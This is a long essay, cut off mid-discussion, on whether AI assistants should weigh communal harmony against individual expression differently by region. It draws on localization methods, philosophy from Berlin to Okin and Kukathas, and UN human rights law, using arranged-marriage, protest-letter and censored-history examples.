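# Should an AI Assistant Weigh Communal Harmony Against Individual Expression Differently in Different Regions?

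## What it means for an assistant to weigh harmony against expression by region

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, give advice and draft text in ordinary language. Few countries can build the most capable ones, so most users have one that a foreign company designed. The same product serves a civil servant in Jakarta and a teenager in Ohio.

Some requests to an assistant set communal harmony against individual expression. Communal harmony means good relations and cohesion within a family, community or nation, which people value for their own sake or for the peace they bring. Individual expression means saying or doing what one thinks is right, including dissenting from family, community or government. The two are often compatible, but when they conflict, the assistant's answer will usually favor one, whether or not anyone at the company planned it. The question here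 is whether that balance should depend on the deployment region, the country or legal territory where a company offers the assistant.

Localization means changing an assistant's language, knowledge, tone, advice or limits for a particular place. Much of it doesn't require weighing harmony against expression. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, recommends crisis lines that suit the user's location, and few people would object to giving a user in Lagos a Nigerian number. The hard cases look more like the following three.

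### Three requests

In request A, a woman's family presses her to accept an arranged match, and she asks an assistant what to do. Jeripity Venkata (2026) put almost this dilemma to three models in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* The proposed spouse is educated, financially stable and from a respected family, but the user feels no emotional connection. The relatives answer that feelings grow after commitment, and they have already begun making plans. Nobody in the story threatens anyone, so the dilemma is a hard question about family life rather than an urgent one about safety.

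In request B, a worker wants help writing a signed open letter against local officials, which the whole town will read. A private petition to the same officials would raise the same complaint with less publicity. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The assistant should decline that and offer a persuasive letter that isn't tailored to a particular reader. Under these rules, the manipulation is the problem, and criticism of the mayor is acceptable.

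In request C, a student asks what happened at a protest that the government forbids people to discuss. OpenAI's example is the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the pro-democracy demonstrations and the massacre of 1989, and adds that China still censors the subject. One of the rejected answers describes the square's monuments, its parades and its place as a symbol of national unity. Much of that answer is accurate, but it leaves out what happened in June 1989.

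Request A is for advice, request B is for help with dissent, and request C is for facts. An argument that holds for one may not hold for the others.

### What could vary

The mildest change is to language and tone. An assistant could answer the woman in Urdu, speak of her parents with the respect customary there, and suggest ways of declining that spare them embarrassment, while still giving her the same options. An assistant can sometimes respect communal harmony with a single answer that readers in Kabul and Copenhagen could both use. For example, OpenAI's model answer to a question about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, credits these councils with preserving social cohesion and also reports the criticism that some rulings breach human rights standards.

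A company could also vary the default, which is what an assistant does when the user has said nothing about their own values. In OpenAI's example, a user wonders whether to leave a boyfriend, and the assistant replies that only the user can decide, then asks when the feelings began to change. That reply, which many readers will find neutral, is less so in request A, because the woman and her family may disagree about whether the decision is hers alone. A regional default might begin by asking what her parents fear, or whether an aunt could speak for her. She can change that default in one sentence by saying that she has decided to refuse and wants help saying so.

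It is more serious for the assistant to vary what it will help with by region. If it drafts the open letter in one country but refuses in another, a worker who is refused cannot change its decision by stating different values. The worker can at least see the refusal, and can write the letter alone or look for another tool.

When an assistant adjusts facts by region, users may lose even that protection, because a person cannot ask for a different setting without knowing that there is one. The student in request C who receives a smooth account of the square's architecture has no way to tell that anything is missing. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization in the company's own consumer products to affect tone but not the substance of facts.

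### What could trigger the change

An assistant can pick up several signals about where a user belongs: the legal territory they connect from, the language they write in, any nationality they mention, and the values they state. These signals often conflict. Suppose the woman in request A grew up in Lahore, lives in Manchester and writes in English. She is connecting from the United Kingdom, but English is used in several dozen countries. If she mentions her nationality, the assistant may assume that she accepts arranged marriage, when she may have moved partly to get away from it, or may approve of the custom and dislike only this man.

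Models respond separately to the language of a prompt and the user's stated country. Jeripity Venkata sent ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some in English and some in the main language of the user's country, with or without an added sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting group obligation first) to 5 (strongly individualist, putting personal choice first). Across nine countries outside the United States, answers to prompts in the local language averaged 3.94 without the country sentence and 3.74 with it. Answers to English prompts with the country sentence averaged 3.71.

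The models differed despite that steady average. When the country was named, using the local language moved Claude's advice about 0.14 points towards the collectivist end and Gemini's about 0.14 points towards the individualist end. It had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5.4. These are small shifts on ten machine-translated dilemmas, and newer models may behave differently. Still, it is hard to see why a Korean speaker should get more family-minded advice from one company's assistant and less from another's, and it seems unlikely that either company chose this.

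Other experiments on prompt language also conflict. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that models' survey answers came closer to those of Chinese participants when the questions were in Chinese, and also when the researchers told the models they were from China. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), which looked for culture-specific styles of thinking instead of values, found that switching between English and Chinese had no dependable effect, and the results of a scene-interpretation task contradicted the prediction. A company that used prompt language as its trigger would rely on a signal whose effect changes with the model and the task.

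Nationality is a stronger signal, but it covers many different kinds of people. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted how people in different societies would rate the appropriateness of everyday behaviour. GPT-5's estimates for students and for the general population correlated across societies at only 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. So the model's estimates for a country depend a good deal on which group the prompt names.

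The user's stated values are the only signal here that describes the individual rather than a population. But most people do not state their values before asking for advice, and someone whose government monitors its citizens may have good reason not to.

### Law, government and people

Defining a region by legal territory also leaves "local standards" ambiguous, since the phrase can refer to a country's law, its government's wishes or its people's values. Law consists of rules that courts and agencies can enforce against the company or the user. A government's wishes go beyond the law, as when officials want silence about a strike that is legal to discuss and convey this through a phone call or a remark about licences. The people's values are what residents think is right, but residents disagree, and every country has internal dissenters who reject the prevailing values of their community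 or country.

The three requests separate these things clearly. In request A, the government may have no view and the law may protect the woman's right to refuse, while all the pressure comes from relatives and neighbours. In request B, the townspeople may welcome criticism of the officials. In request C, the ban is good evidence of what the government wants but poor evidence of what the public wants, since a government has little need to forbid a conversation nobody wants to have.

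OpenAI's rule on this point is that the assistant should operate within local law for local deployments, subject to red-line commitments on safety and human rights. If the law forces the assistant to omit something that the company's other rules would not, it must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. In request C, the student would still not get the facts but would know that they were missing. The rule also requires the company to ask an official who wants something removed which law requires it, which the company may find awkward.

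### How companies build variation in

A company has four main ways to make an assistant behave differently in one country. The simplest is the system prompt, a block of text that the company places before the conversation and users normally do not see. The company could add a line telling the assistant that people in this country tend to consult their families about marriage. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used the same method, putting American or Chinese cultural instructions into the system prompt, in English and in simplified Chinese, and comparing the survey answers.

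How firmly such a line binds the assistant depends on its rank. Under OpenAI's scheme, the company's own system messages override instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on its models), and developers' instructions override those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and even contextual cues can override them. A regional instruction at guideline level is therefore a default that the woman in request A can override by explaining what she wants. The same instruction in a company system message could apply no matter what she says.

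In retrieval, the assistant searches a store of local documents, copies the relevant passages into its working text and uses them to answer. For request B, it might find the defamation statute and the procedure for petitions, and the worker would get better advice. If the store contained only ministry press releases, the same process would give the worker a much worse picture.

An output filter is a separate program that checks the draft answer and blocks or replaces it before the user sees it. In request C, the model may write a full account of the protest, which the filter then replaces with an apology because it matched the protest's name. Such filters are crude, and one that matches names will block a history essay as well as a call to march.

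Fine-tuning changes an assistant most deeply. It means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand conversations in which a counsellor recommends patience with one's parents. A form called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, takes less computing power. It trains a small set of added weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) and leaves the original ones fixed, so a company could keep one model and attach a different add-on for each country. An outsider who obtained a system prompt could read it, but the numbers in a LoRA add-on would reveal very little, so the outsider would have to question the model and compare its answers.

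### Changed weights and changed circumstances

Comparing answers has a trap in it. Two users in two countries may get different advice because the assistant gives harmony a different importance in each place, or because it gives harmony the same importance and the facts differ. A small calculation for request B separates these explanations. Let *w* be the importance of cohesion, between 0 and 1, and score each course of action as follows:

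score = *w* × cohesion + (1 − *w*) × expression − expected harm to the user

Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, so a one-in-five chance of a penalty rated 10 counts as 2. In this example, the open letter scores 2 for cohesion and 8 for expression, and the private petition scores 6 for cohesion and 4 for expression. All these numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that any assistant computes such a sum.

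| Importance of cohesion (*w*) | Expected harm from the letter | Open letter | Private petition | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 5.6 | 4.8 | Letter |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | Petition |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | Petition |

With no legal risk, the letter scores higher than the petition whenever *w* is below 0.5. Raising *w* to 0.6 makes the petition score higher, which reflects a change in values. In the bottom row, *w* is back at 0.4, but the petition still scores higher because the letter now carries an expected legal penalty of 2, and any penalty above 0.8 would have been enough. Someone who saw only the recommendation "send a petition" could not tell whether it came from a change in values or from legal risk.

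To find out why the assistant recommended the petition, a tester can tell it that the worker has moved abroad and faces no penalty, then ask again. If the assistant now recommends the open letter, the penalty was the reason for its earlier advice. If it still prefers the petition, it is probably giving cohesion more importance, although it may also believe that an open letter would do unusual damage in a small town. That is a factual belief and needs a separate test.

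The distinction affects what a company has to justify. OpenAI requires its assistant to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. An assistant that keeps *w* at 0.4 everywhere and accounts for each country's penalties meets that requirement, even though its advice differs by country. A company that raises *w* for one country must also argue that living there makes the worker's situation different in some way beyond the law and the likely consequences.

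Even if *w* is held constant, a government can make the assistant's advice to its citizens more cautious by raising the penalty for open letters. The best protection against this may be for the assistant to state the risk and let the worker decide how much it matters. A worker who has thought about the possible fine and counts it as 0.5 instead of 2 gets a score of 5.1 for the letter and 4.8 for the petition, and so has a sound reason to publish the letter.

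The formula also works only if cohesion and expression can be traded against each other on one scale. Value pluralists, who hold that several real values can conflict without any single correct ranking, would deny that there is a right *w*. Some duties may also be limits on what an assistant can do rather than quantities to trade. OpenAI's highest-ranking rules are limits of this kind, so the letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities stays ruled out however well it would score. In Request C, if *w* is high enough, a soothing falsehood about the protest will outscore the truth. Anyone who believes that an assistant must not lie to the student will reject the falsehood whatever the value of *w*, and will use the formula, if at all, only to choose among honest answers.

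## Philosophical arguments for and against letting the balance differ

The best-known value pluralist is the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he rejected the idea that moral decisions could be made by calculation. He thought people face "choices between ends equally ultimate" and must often sacrifice part of one end to realize another.

From there it seems a short way to an assistant that varies by region:

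1. Communal harmony and individual expression are both real values, and neither is a disguised form of the other.
2. They sometimes conflict, and no common scale shows which should win.
3. So a society that usually puts harmony first is not making a mistake, and neither is one that usually puts expression first.
4. An assistant should therefore follow the ranking of the society where a company deploys it.

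Berlin defended the first two steps, and the third is a fair reading of him if it has limits. He did not hold the relativist view that right and wrong depend on a culture's beliefs. *Berlin on Pluralism* (Shunya's Notes, 2007) reproduces a passage in which he supposes that the number of human values is finite, perhaps 26 or 74 or 122, so a person who does not pursue one of them can still understand why someone else does. A woman in Ohio who would never let her parents choose her husband can see the value of a match between two families that trust each other. Berlin placed some conduct outside this range, such as massacring minorities, punishing people under retroactive laws, and ordering children to denounce their parents, and he held that no sovereign could make such acts acceptable by legalizing them.

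### From plural values to a regional majority

The fourth step is the problem. Berlin wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that values can clash "between cultures, or groups in the same culture, or between you and me", and also within one person. Families in Lahore disagree about how much a daughter's wishes should count, and the daughter may want both to please her parents and to choose for herself. Anyone who wants the assistant to follow "Lahore's ranking" must pick one of several rankings, and needs a further premise about who speaks for the city. It could be the majority, the government, the elders of each family or the user.

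Democracies settle disagreements by majority largely because some decisions have to bind everyone, such as which side of the road to drive on. An assistant doesn't have to make one decision for everyone. It can help one woman refuse an arranged marriage and help her cousin accept one, so the fact that most of their neighbours would side with the parents is no reason to give the first woman worse help. Berlin, drawing on the French liberal Benjamin Constant, added that a person who loses liberty to family, friends or fellow citizens has lost it just as effectively as one who loses it to a king.

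The majority's view is still useful as evidence of what an individual user wants. If most users in a place would want their parents consulted, an assistant that knows nothing else about a user will be right more often if it assumes she wants this too. This supports a default that the user can change, but it doesn't justify the company in keeping that default once she has rejected it.

The same lecture offers a better argument for variation, which concerns pride more than ranking. People want recognition from their own group as well as freedom, and they may prefer rough treatment from one of their own to considerate treatment from a stranger. Berlin's example was the citizen of a newly independent Asian or African state, who complains less about rude compatriots than he once did about a "cautious, just, gentle, well meaning administrator from outside". An assistant built in California that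 patiently invites a Pakistani family to reconsider its customs is much like that administrator. The family might reasonably resent it even if all its advice were sound.

But Berlin wrote a page earlier that the person who wants recognition also hates being classed as "a statistical unit" with no purposes of her own. An assistant that assumes she is deferential because she says "I am from Pakistan" treats her this way. A company can show respect for her group through language, tone and accurate knowledge of its customs, without guessing what she has decided.

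### Harmony with room for disagreement

Communitarian philosophers object to starting from the individual alone. They argue that people form their aims inside families and communities they did not choose, so damaging those communities harms the people in them. An adviser who counts only an individual's preferences therefore leaves out part of her own good. Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught for many years in China, applied this argument to East Asia in *East Meets West* (2000). He argued that defenders of human rights there should build on local traditions, and that those traditions may justify different priorities, such as a stronger duty to support elderly parents.

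Confucian writers give a more exact account of what such a community is for. In *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony*, the philosopher Chenyang Li (2006) calls harmony, or *he*, probably the most cherished ideal in Chinese culture, and he defends it on the basis of value pluralism. Harmony in this sense depends on differences and is not the same as agreement. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, contrasts *he* with *tong*, or sameness, and says that the exemplary person seeks harmony and not sameness, while the petty person does the reverse. In the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, the minister Yan Zi explains the difference with soup. A cook needs fish, vinegar, salt and fire, and nobody would eat a soup made by adding water to water. Likewise, a good minister points out what is wrong with the ruler's plan, because one who approves whatever the ruler approves contributes nothing.

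So a government that forbids talk of a protest for the sake of harmony is pursuing sameness. A Confucian default would give the assistant no reason to hide the facts from the student in request C. In request B, the assistant might suggest a petition before an open letter, since Yan Zi's minister speaks to the ruler directly, but it would hardly tell the worker to keep quiet.

Request A is harder. The *Analects* advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents and to stay respectful if the parents do not listen, but readers have long disagreed about whether that means giving in. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. The tradition gives the woman a clearer right to object than to refuse, and its usual examples of honest dissenters are ministers and sons. Wong (2020), in *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement*, finds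 ways for harmony and freedom to support each other but accepts that they may always come into conflict. For such conflicts, Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, proposes that relatives should ideally act out of mutual care rather than cite rights at one another, but that the weaker party can fall back on rights when care fails. An assistant that followed Chan would first help the woman talk to her parents, and would tell her what the law offers if talking turned into coercion.

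Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, built a comparable theory from ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other people. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), he proposed that an action is right to the extent that it produces harmony and reduces discord. People are in harmony when they share a way of life, thinking of themselves as "we", and care about one another's good. Parents who arrange a marriage out of concern for their daughter, and with her cooperation, do both, but parents who force a marriage on her do not, because people who coerce each other are not sharing a life in Metz's sense. The theory leaves open how much discord an honest refusal may cause before the person refusing is at fault.

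These arguments don't yet support regional variation. Metz offered his principle as a universal rival to utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and Li recommends the Confucian approach for world philosophy and world politics. If they are right, assistants should give harmony more weight everywhere. One could argue for giving it more weight only in Seoul or Durban by adding that harmony matters there because people there believe in it, which is relativism. One could also add that people there have more to lose from a quarrel because relatives supply their housing, childcare and work. That may often be true, but it is a difference in circumstances rather than values, as with the fine for the open letter.

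### The Asian values debate

Politicians made a blunter case. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, told the journalist Fareed Zakaria in a 1994 interview for *Foreign Affairs* that Eastern societies "believe that the individual exists in the context of his family". Lee called the family the building brick of society, credited family self-reliance with East Asia's economic success, and warned Americans not to foist their system on societies where it would not work. Several Asian governments had made related claims at a United Nations conference in Vienna the year before. The argument is that East Asians hold different values and institutions fail where they clash with a people's values, so East Asian governments should not copy Western democracy and its individual rights.

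*Is Culture Destiny?* (Kim, 1994) was a reply to Lee in the same journal. Kim Dae-jung was a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had once sentenced to death, and he became president in 1998. He wrote that Asian governments intrude further into family life than Western ones. South Korea, for example, required households to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings to receive government directives, and Singapore regulated chewing gum. Kim argued that a culture that kept order by itself would not need so much policing. He also drew on the tradition Lee had invoked. The philosopher Mencius put the people first, the country second and the king third, and held that subjects could overthrow a ruler who governed badly. Confucian scholars learned that they had a paramount duty to remonstrate with a monarch who erred. Kim added that cultures change, and that industrial growth was already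 making family-centred societies more individualist.

Kim reads some of this history generously. He praises the founder of the Qin dynasty for fairness and the rule of law, though Chinese tradition remembers that emperor for burning books. A people's right to depose a tyrant is also very different from a daughter's right to turn down a suitor. But Kim does show that people within Asian culture can dispute Lee's account of it, since both he and Mencius belong to that culture.

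The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, divided the modern commitment to freedom into the claim that freedom matters for the people who count and the claim that everyone counts equally. Aristotle accepted the first claim but excluded women and slaves from the second. Kautilya, an Indian writer on government in the fourth century BCE, protected the upper classes from enslavement but accepted it for others. A century later, the emperor Ashoka asked for toleration of everyone, including the forest tribes. Europe and Asia therefore each had parts of the modern idea before the Enlightenment, but neither had all of it. On Sen's account, quoting authoritarian passages from Confucius proves little, because one could do the same with Plato or Augustine. A defender of Asian values would have to show that Asian traditions lack passages in favour of freedom.

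Sen also distinguishes loyalty to family from loyalty to the state, which Lee's supporters treat as one. A governor boasted to Confucius of a man so honest that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answered that among his people fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that there was integrity in this. Family and state can require opposite things, so a company that gives "harmony" more weight in a country must specify whether it means harmony within the family or with the state. Confucius and Berlin, some 2,400 years apart, both recoiled from a child denouncing a parent.

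Lee also defended authoritarian government on economic grounds. Sen found no general relation between political rights and growth in the studies then available, and pointed to Botswana, a democracy with one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. His most useful reply for the present question is that the rights at stake belong to Singaporeans, not Americans. Singapore may have excellent reasons to resist American pressure, but resentment of the West does not entitle its government to silence a Singaporean who wants to speak. Someone could still accept Sen's history and believe that a typical user in Seoul today wants family-minded advice, because the diversity of a tradition does not show what present-day Koreans prefer.

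### Rawls on decent peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls gave a more careful reason for tolerating non-liberal societies. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked which of these societies liberal peoples should accept as equals. A "decent" people does not attack its neighbours. It secures basic human rights, including freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, and its law aims at the good of all its members. It consults them as members of groups, and its officials must hear dissent and give it a serious answer. Rawls imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that reserves high office for Muslims but lets people of other religions worship freely. He argued that liberal governments should not punish Kazanistan for this, because contempt causes bitterness and a decent people can reform itself. By analogy, a technology company should respect such a society's priorities rather than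 correct them.

Rawls was writing about what governments owe one another, and he mainly ruled out coercion. A foreign ministry would be coercing a country if it cut off trade over marriage customs, but an assistant coerces nobody by helping one woman word a refusal. Tolerating a social order doesn't commit an outsider to helping enforce it. Sen goes further, arguing that a foreigner needs no permission from a repressive government to help someone whose liberties it violates. Rawls also requires decent societies to hear dissent, so an assistant that would not help the worker in request B write to his officials would be less tolerant than the officials have to be. Any company that used the decency test would have to publish a list of decent countries, and it seems unlikely that one would.

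The analogy still holds in part. An assistant that volunteered criticism of arranged marriage to every user in a country, millions of times a month, would begin to resemble the foreign pressure Rawls warned against. His warning is a good reason for an assistant not to campaign, but the assistant can still help anyone who asks.

### Dissenters inside the group

Every argument so far for deferring to a community has trouble with members who dissent. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave three reasons why custom should not decide for a dissenter. The experience behind the custom may be narrow or misinterpreted. The custom may suit ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, when her character or circumstances are unusual. And even if it suits her, she exercises no judgement by following it merely because it is the custom. The second reason counts directly against a regional default that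 users cannot change, because a regional average describes ordinary people in ordinary circumstances. Mill is an awkward source for defenders of a universal standard, though, because he excluded what he called backward societies from his principle of liberty and accepted despotism over them if it aimed at their improvement.

Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher at Stanford, argued in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) that the people who speak publicly for a culture are mostly men. People hand down much of a culture at home, where the division of work affects who has time for public life. When women complain, male elites around the world reply, "But this is our culture." In a talk three years later, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin said that anyone claiming rights for a group must make sure its women have a say, not only its elders or its men. A company that sets its regional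 default after meeting with ministries and religious councils would fail that test, even if it consulted them sincerely.

Some critics call this cultural imperialism. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001) dismisses that charge because many non-Western women make the same complaints about their own traditions. He still disagrees with Okin about nearly all the implications of her argument. He objects that she shows a conflict between women's freedom and respect for cultures but doesn't fully explain why freedom should take priority.

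The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, whom Okin calls the foremost defender of cultural group rights, distinguished two kinds of group claims in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He defended many external protections, such as subsidies for a minority language, which shield a group from decisions of the larger society. He rejected internal restrictions, such as penalties for leaving the group's religion, which stop its own members from dissenting. For an assistant, the distinction is fairly clear at the extremes. An assistant that speaks good Urdu and describes Pakistani marriage customs without caricature protects a culture from being overwhelmed by a foreign one, but if it declines to draft a daughter's refusal of a marriage, it helps restrict her.

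Okin worries about everything between those extremes, because much restriction happens informally within the household, where there is no rule to strike down. An assistant that always starts with the parents' feelings by default is a small example of this. It puts the same pressure on the woman again without forbidding her anything, even though she may have consulted it to get away from that pressure.

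Kukathas resolves the conflict in favour of toleration. He rejects special group rights, and he would also stop the state from reforming illiberal communities by force. In his theory, set out in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), the freedom to leave protects the individual, so a community may live by rules that outsiders dislike as long as its members have that freedom.

Okin replied to arguments of this kind with the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that how easily people can leave affects how much say they have while they stay. She described a Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and five children. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her, but after a public outcry the government passed a law in 1986 to overturn the judgment. A wife who can expect poverty after divorce has little power within her marriage. A right to leave that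 exists only on paper therefore protects very few people, and it fails those with the least money and the fewest friends outside the group.

If the freedom to leave is what makes it tolerable to let communities alone, people must know how to use that freedom. Kukathas should therefore accept that an assistant would undermine his argument, the most permissive one for respecting regional sensitivities, if it left out the marriage laws, the shelters and the cousin's spare room because of those sensitivities.

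### A uniform default also ranks values

A company whose assistant gives every user in the world the same answer still takes a side in the dispute. Berlin observed that people who protest against censorship assume that it blocks a fundamental human need, while its defenders assume that something else ranks higher, so both groups are ranking values. If an assistant tells everyone who asks about a relationship that only they can decide, the company has put personal choice above family judgement in every country. Kukathas reports a complaint of this sort by the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who thinks that Okin treats liberal ideas as self-evident when they have only a limited place in a morally diverse world.

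One defence of the uniform default is equal treatment, meaning that two women with the same problem should get the same help. This is a good reason to use the same method with everyone, but a weaker reason to give everyone the same answer, because a doctor who asks every patient the same questions will still prescribe different treatments.

Another defence is that users can correct some mistakes more easily than others. If the assistant assumes that the woman will decide for herself but she would rather follow her parents, she can say so, and it will help her do that. If it assumes that she will defer but she would rather refuse, she may never find out that it would have helped her. This argument is persuasive about giving information but less so about giving advice. Both a breach with parents and a bad marriage can last for decades, which suggests that an assistant should be slow to push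 a user in either direction.

Berlin himself used pluralism to support freedom of choice. He argued that people value this freedom so highly because ultimate ends conflict and no final harmony will remove the need to choose between them. The philosopher John Gray later objected that if values have no single ranking, freedom of choice is just one more value, and a society may rank it low. Gray seems right that pluralism alone cannot put liberty first, and Berlin never claimed that liberty always wins. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the online archive's page on *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he accepted goods such as security and peace as adequate reasons for limiting it. The argument for choice needs an extra premise, for instance that when a loss is unavoidable, the person who will bear most of it should choose. That is a moral claim, and a company that relies on it should say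 so, but it is a modest one and hard to deny in request A, since the woman is the one who will be married.

### The arranged match under both positions

Suppose the woman in request A writes from Lahore and has said nothing about her values.

A company that favours regional defaults would have the assistant begin with the woman's family. It might ask what her parents admire in the man and how withdrawing now would harm them, then suggest another meeting, and mention refusal only towards the end. The company could say that most users in her region want this kind of advice, that she may depend heavily on her relatives, and that a foreign product should not preach. Under a single worldwide default, the assistant would first tell her that a lack of connection is reason enough to decline, and then discuss how to tell her parents.

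Both answers fail some users. When the assistant puts family first, a woman who was close to refusing a suitor takes the order of its suggestions as a judgment that she should accept him. Her cousin, who quite likes her own suitor and is only normally nervous, is poorly served by an answer that puts individual choice first, because she concludes from the assistant's confident reply that nervousness is a reason not to go ahead.

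The philosophers give both companies less support than they might hope for. Chan, Metz and Kymlicka could all accept an answer that starts with the parents, but none of them offers a reason to hide from the user that she may refuse, or to turn her away when she asks for help with the wording. Justifying either would require an authority over her like the one the Mughal emperor Akbar assumed in the 1590s. Sen admires Akbar for letting his subjects choose their religion, but notes that the same decrees would have forced a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover to return to her father's family. On the other side, nothing in Mill, Sen or Okin requires the assistant to assume that the user wants to defy anyone.

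People can still disagree about the order and emphasis of the first reply, when the assistant knows nothing about her yet. The assistant could avoid much of the guesswork by asking how much her parents' wishes matter to her and whether she feels free to say no. A strict traditionalist would object even to this, because the question treats her parents' wishes as something for her to weigh. Any wording of the question would draw the same objection, and a company whose assistant asks it everywhere has to be willing to defend asking it.

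## What human rights law lets countries decide for themselves

Governments have negotiated for decades over how far a community may limit what its members say. The main treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). According to Wikipedia's article on the treaty, 175 states have joined it, including Pakistan and Indonesia. China signed in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the treaty's rules on expression do not bind China.

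Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, everyone has duties to the community, "in which alone the free and full development of his personality is possible". The Declaration also allows laws to limit rights on grounds of morality, public order and the general welfare, but that doesn't make those grounds the source of the rights. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer therefore goes further than the text when he concludes, from passages such as the one on duties, that the individual is "inherently subordinated" to the political community, in a draft commentary on business and human rights (Backer 2026).

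### The three-part test

Article 19 of the Covenant first protects everyone's right to hold opinions without interference, and it allows no exceptions. It then protects the freedom to look for, receive and pass on "information and ideas of all kinds", within and across borders. This freedom covers the worker in request B, who wants to publish a letter, and the student in request C, who wants an answer.

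A state may restrict expression, though not opinion, if it meets three conditions. The independent experts who monitor the Covenant explained them in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011):

1. **Law.** A published law must provide for the restriction. It must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. Traditional, religious and other customary law does not count.
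2. **Aim.** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be able to achieve its aim, intrude as little as possible and be in proportion to what it protects. The state must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

States sign a treaty but not the general comment that gives guidance on it. In *Article 19*, Coliver still expected the comment to carry strong weight with courts, and to matter most in Asia and the Middle East, which had no regional human rights tribunals.

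Communal harmony is not on the list of aims, but parts of it fall under aims that are, such as public order and the rights of "others". The UN Human Rights Committee takes "others" to include the members of a religious or ethnic community. In a Canadian case, the Committee accepted that a school district could move a teacher to a non-teaching job after he published material hostile to a religious community, because children of that faith attended the district's schools. No listed aim allows a government to restrict expression simply because it finds public quarrels unseemly.

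Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that, as quoted by the legal newsletter IRIS, "constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". This is the Covenant's strongest protection for peace between communities, but it is narrow. Even these prohibitions must pass the three-part test, and the Covenant doesn't require states to ban any other kind of expression.

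### The test applied to the letter and the protest

To stop the worker's open letter, the government first has to name a law. A call from the mayor's office or a custom of deferring to one's elders doesn't count. A statute against "disturbing social harmony" may not qualify either, because nobody could tell from those words which letters it forbids. An ordinary defamation statute probably would.

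The second condition is easier to meet, since officials have reputations and towns need public order, so most of the argument is about necessity. The UN Human Rights Committee especially values debate about public figures and institutions. It holds that insulting an official does not by itself justify a penalty and that states should not prohibit criticism of the administration. It also says that defamation laws should accept truth as a defence and never lead to prison. The closest precedent is a South Korean case in which the Committee rejected a restriction on a statement that supported a labour dispute and called for a national strike. National security did not justify silencing that statement, and it is hard to see how a letter about one town's officials could be more dangerous.

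Local facts can still change the result. If the letter called on the town to attack the officials' religious community, Article 20 would require the state to prohibit it. If there had been a riot the week before, the authorities might be able to stop the worker, for a few days, from reading the letter aloud in the main square, provided they could show the danger. They would have a much weaker reason to stop anyone from printing it.

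In request C, the student wants to know what happened at the protest. If the government enforces its ban through a confidential list of topics that it sends to technology companies, the ban fails the first condition because the student cannot read the list. A published ban might meet that condition, and officials would then cite national security or public order. But they would also have to show how one student's knowledge of the protest threatens either one now, which is harder the older the protest is. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the law to mean that a state may not use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security, or use a general prohibition to penalize opinions about historical facts, even mistaken ones.

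In 1996 the Committee accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill Jews. It reasoned that his statements could strengthen antisemitism and that the Jewish community was entitled to live free from fear of it. Countries can therefore restrict some speech about history, but the justification in this case was harm to living people, and a student who asks what happened in a square doesn't threaten anyone in that way.

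The Committee wrote its comment more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, but the comment covers websites, search engines and any other electronic system for spreading information. Under the comment, restrictions on these systems should generally target specific content. A filter that blocks every answer containing the protest's name would be hard to defend as the least intrusive means available.

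### Two answers on local morals

The European Convention on Human Rights contains a very similar test, but the court that applies it gives governments more discretion. In 1971 Richard Handyside, a London publisher, was about to issue an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included a section on sex. The police seized hundreds of copies, and the English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws. Handyside had a good argument that the ban was unnecessary, since translations circulated freely in most Council of Europe countries and the authorities in Northern Ireland took no action against the book.

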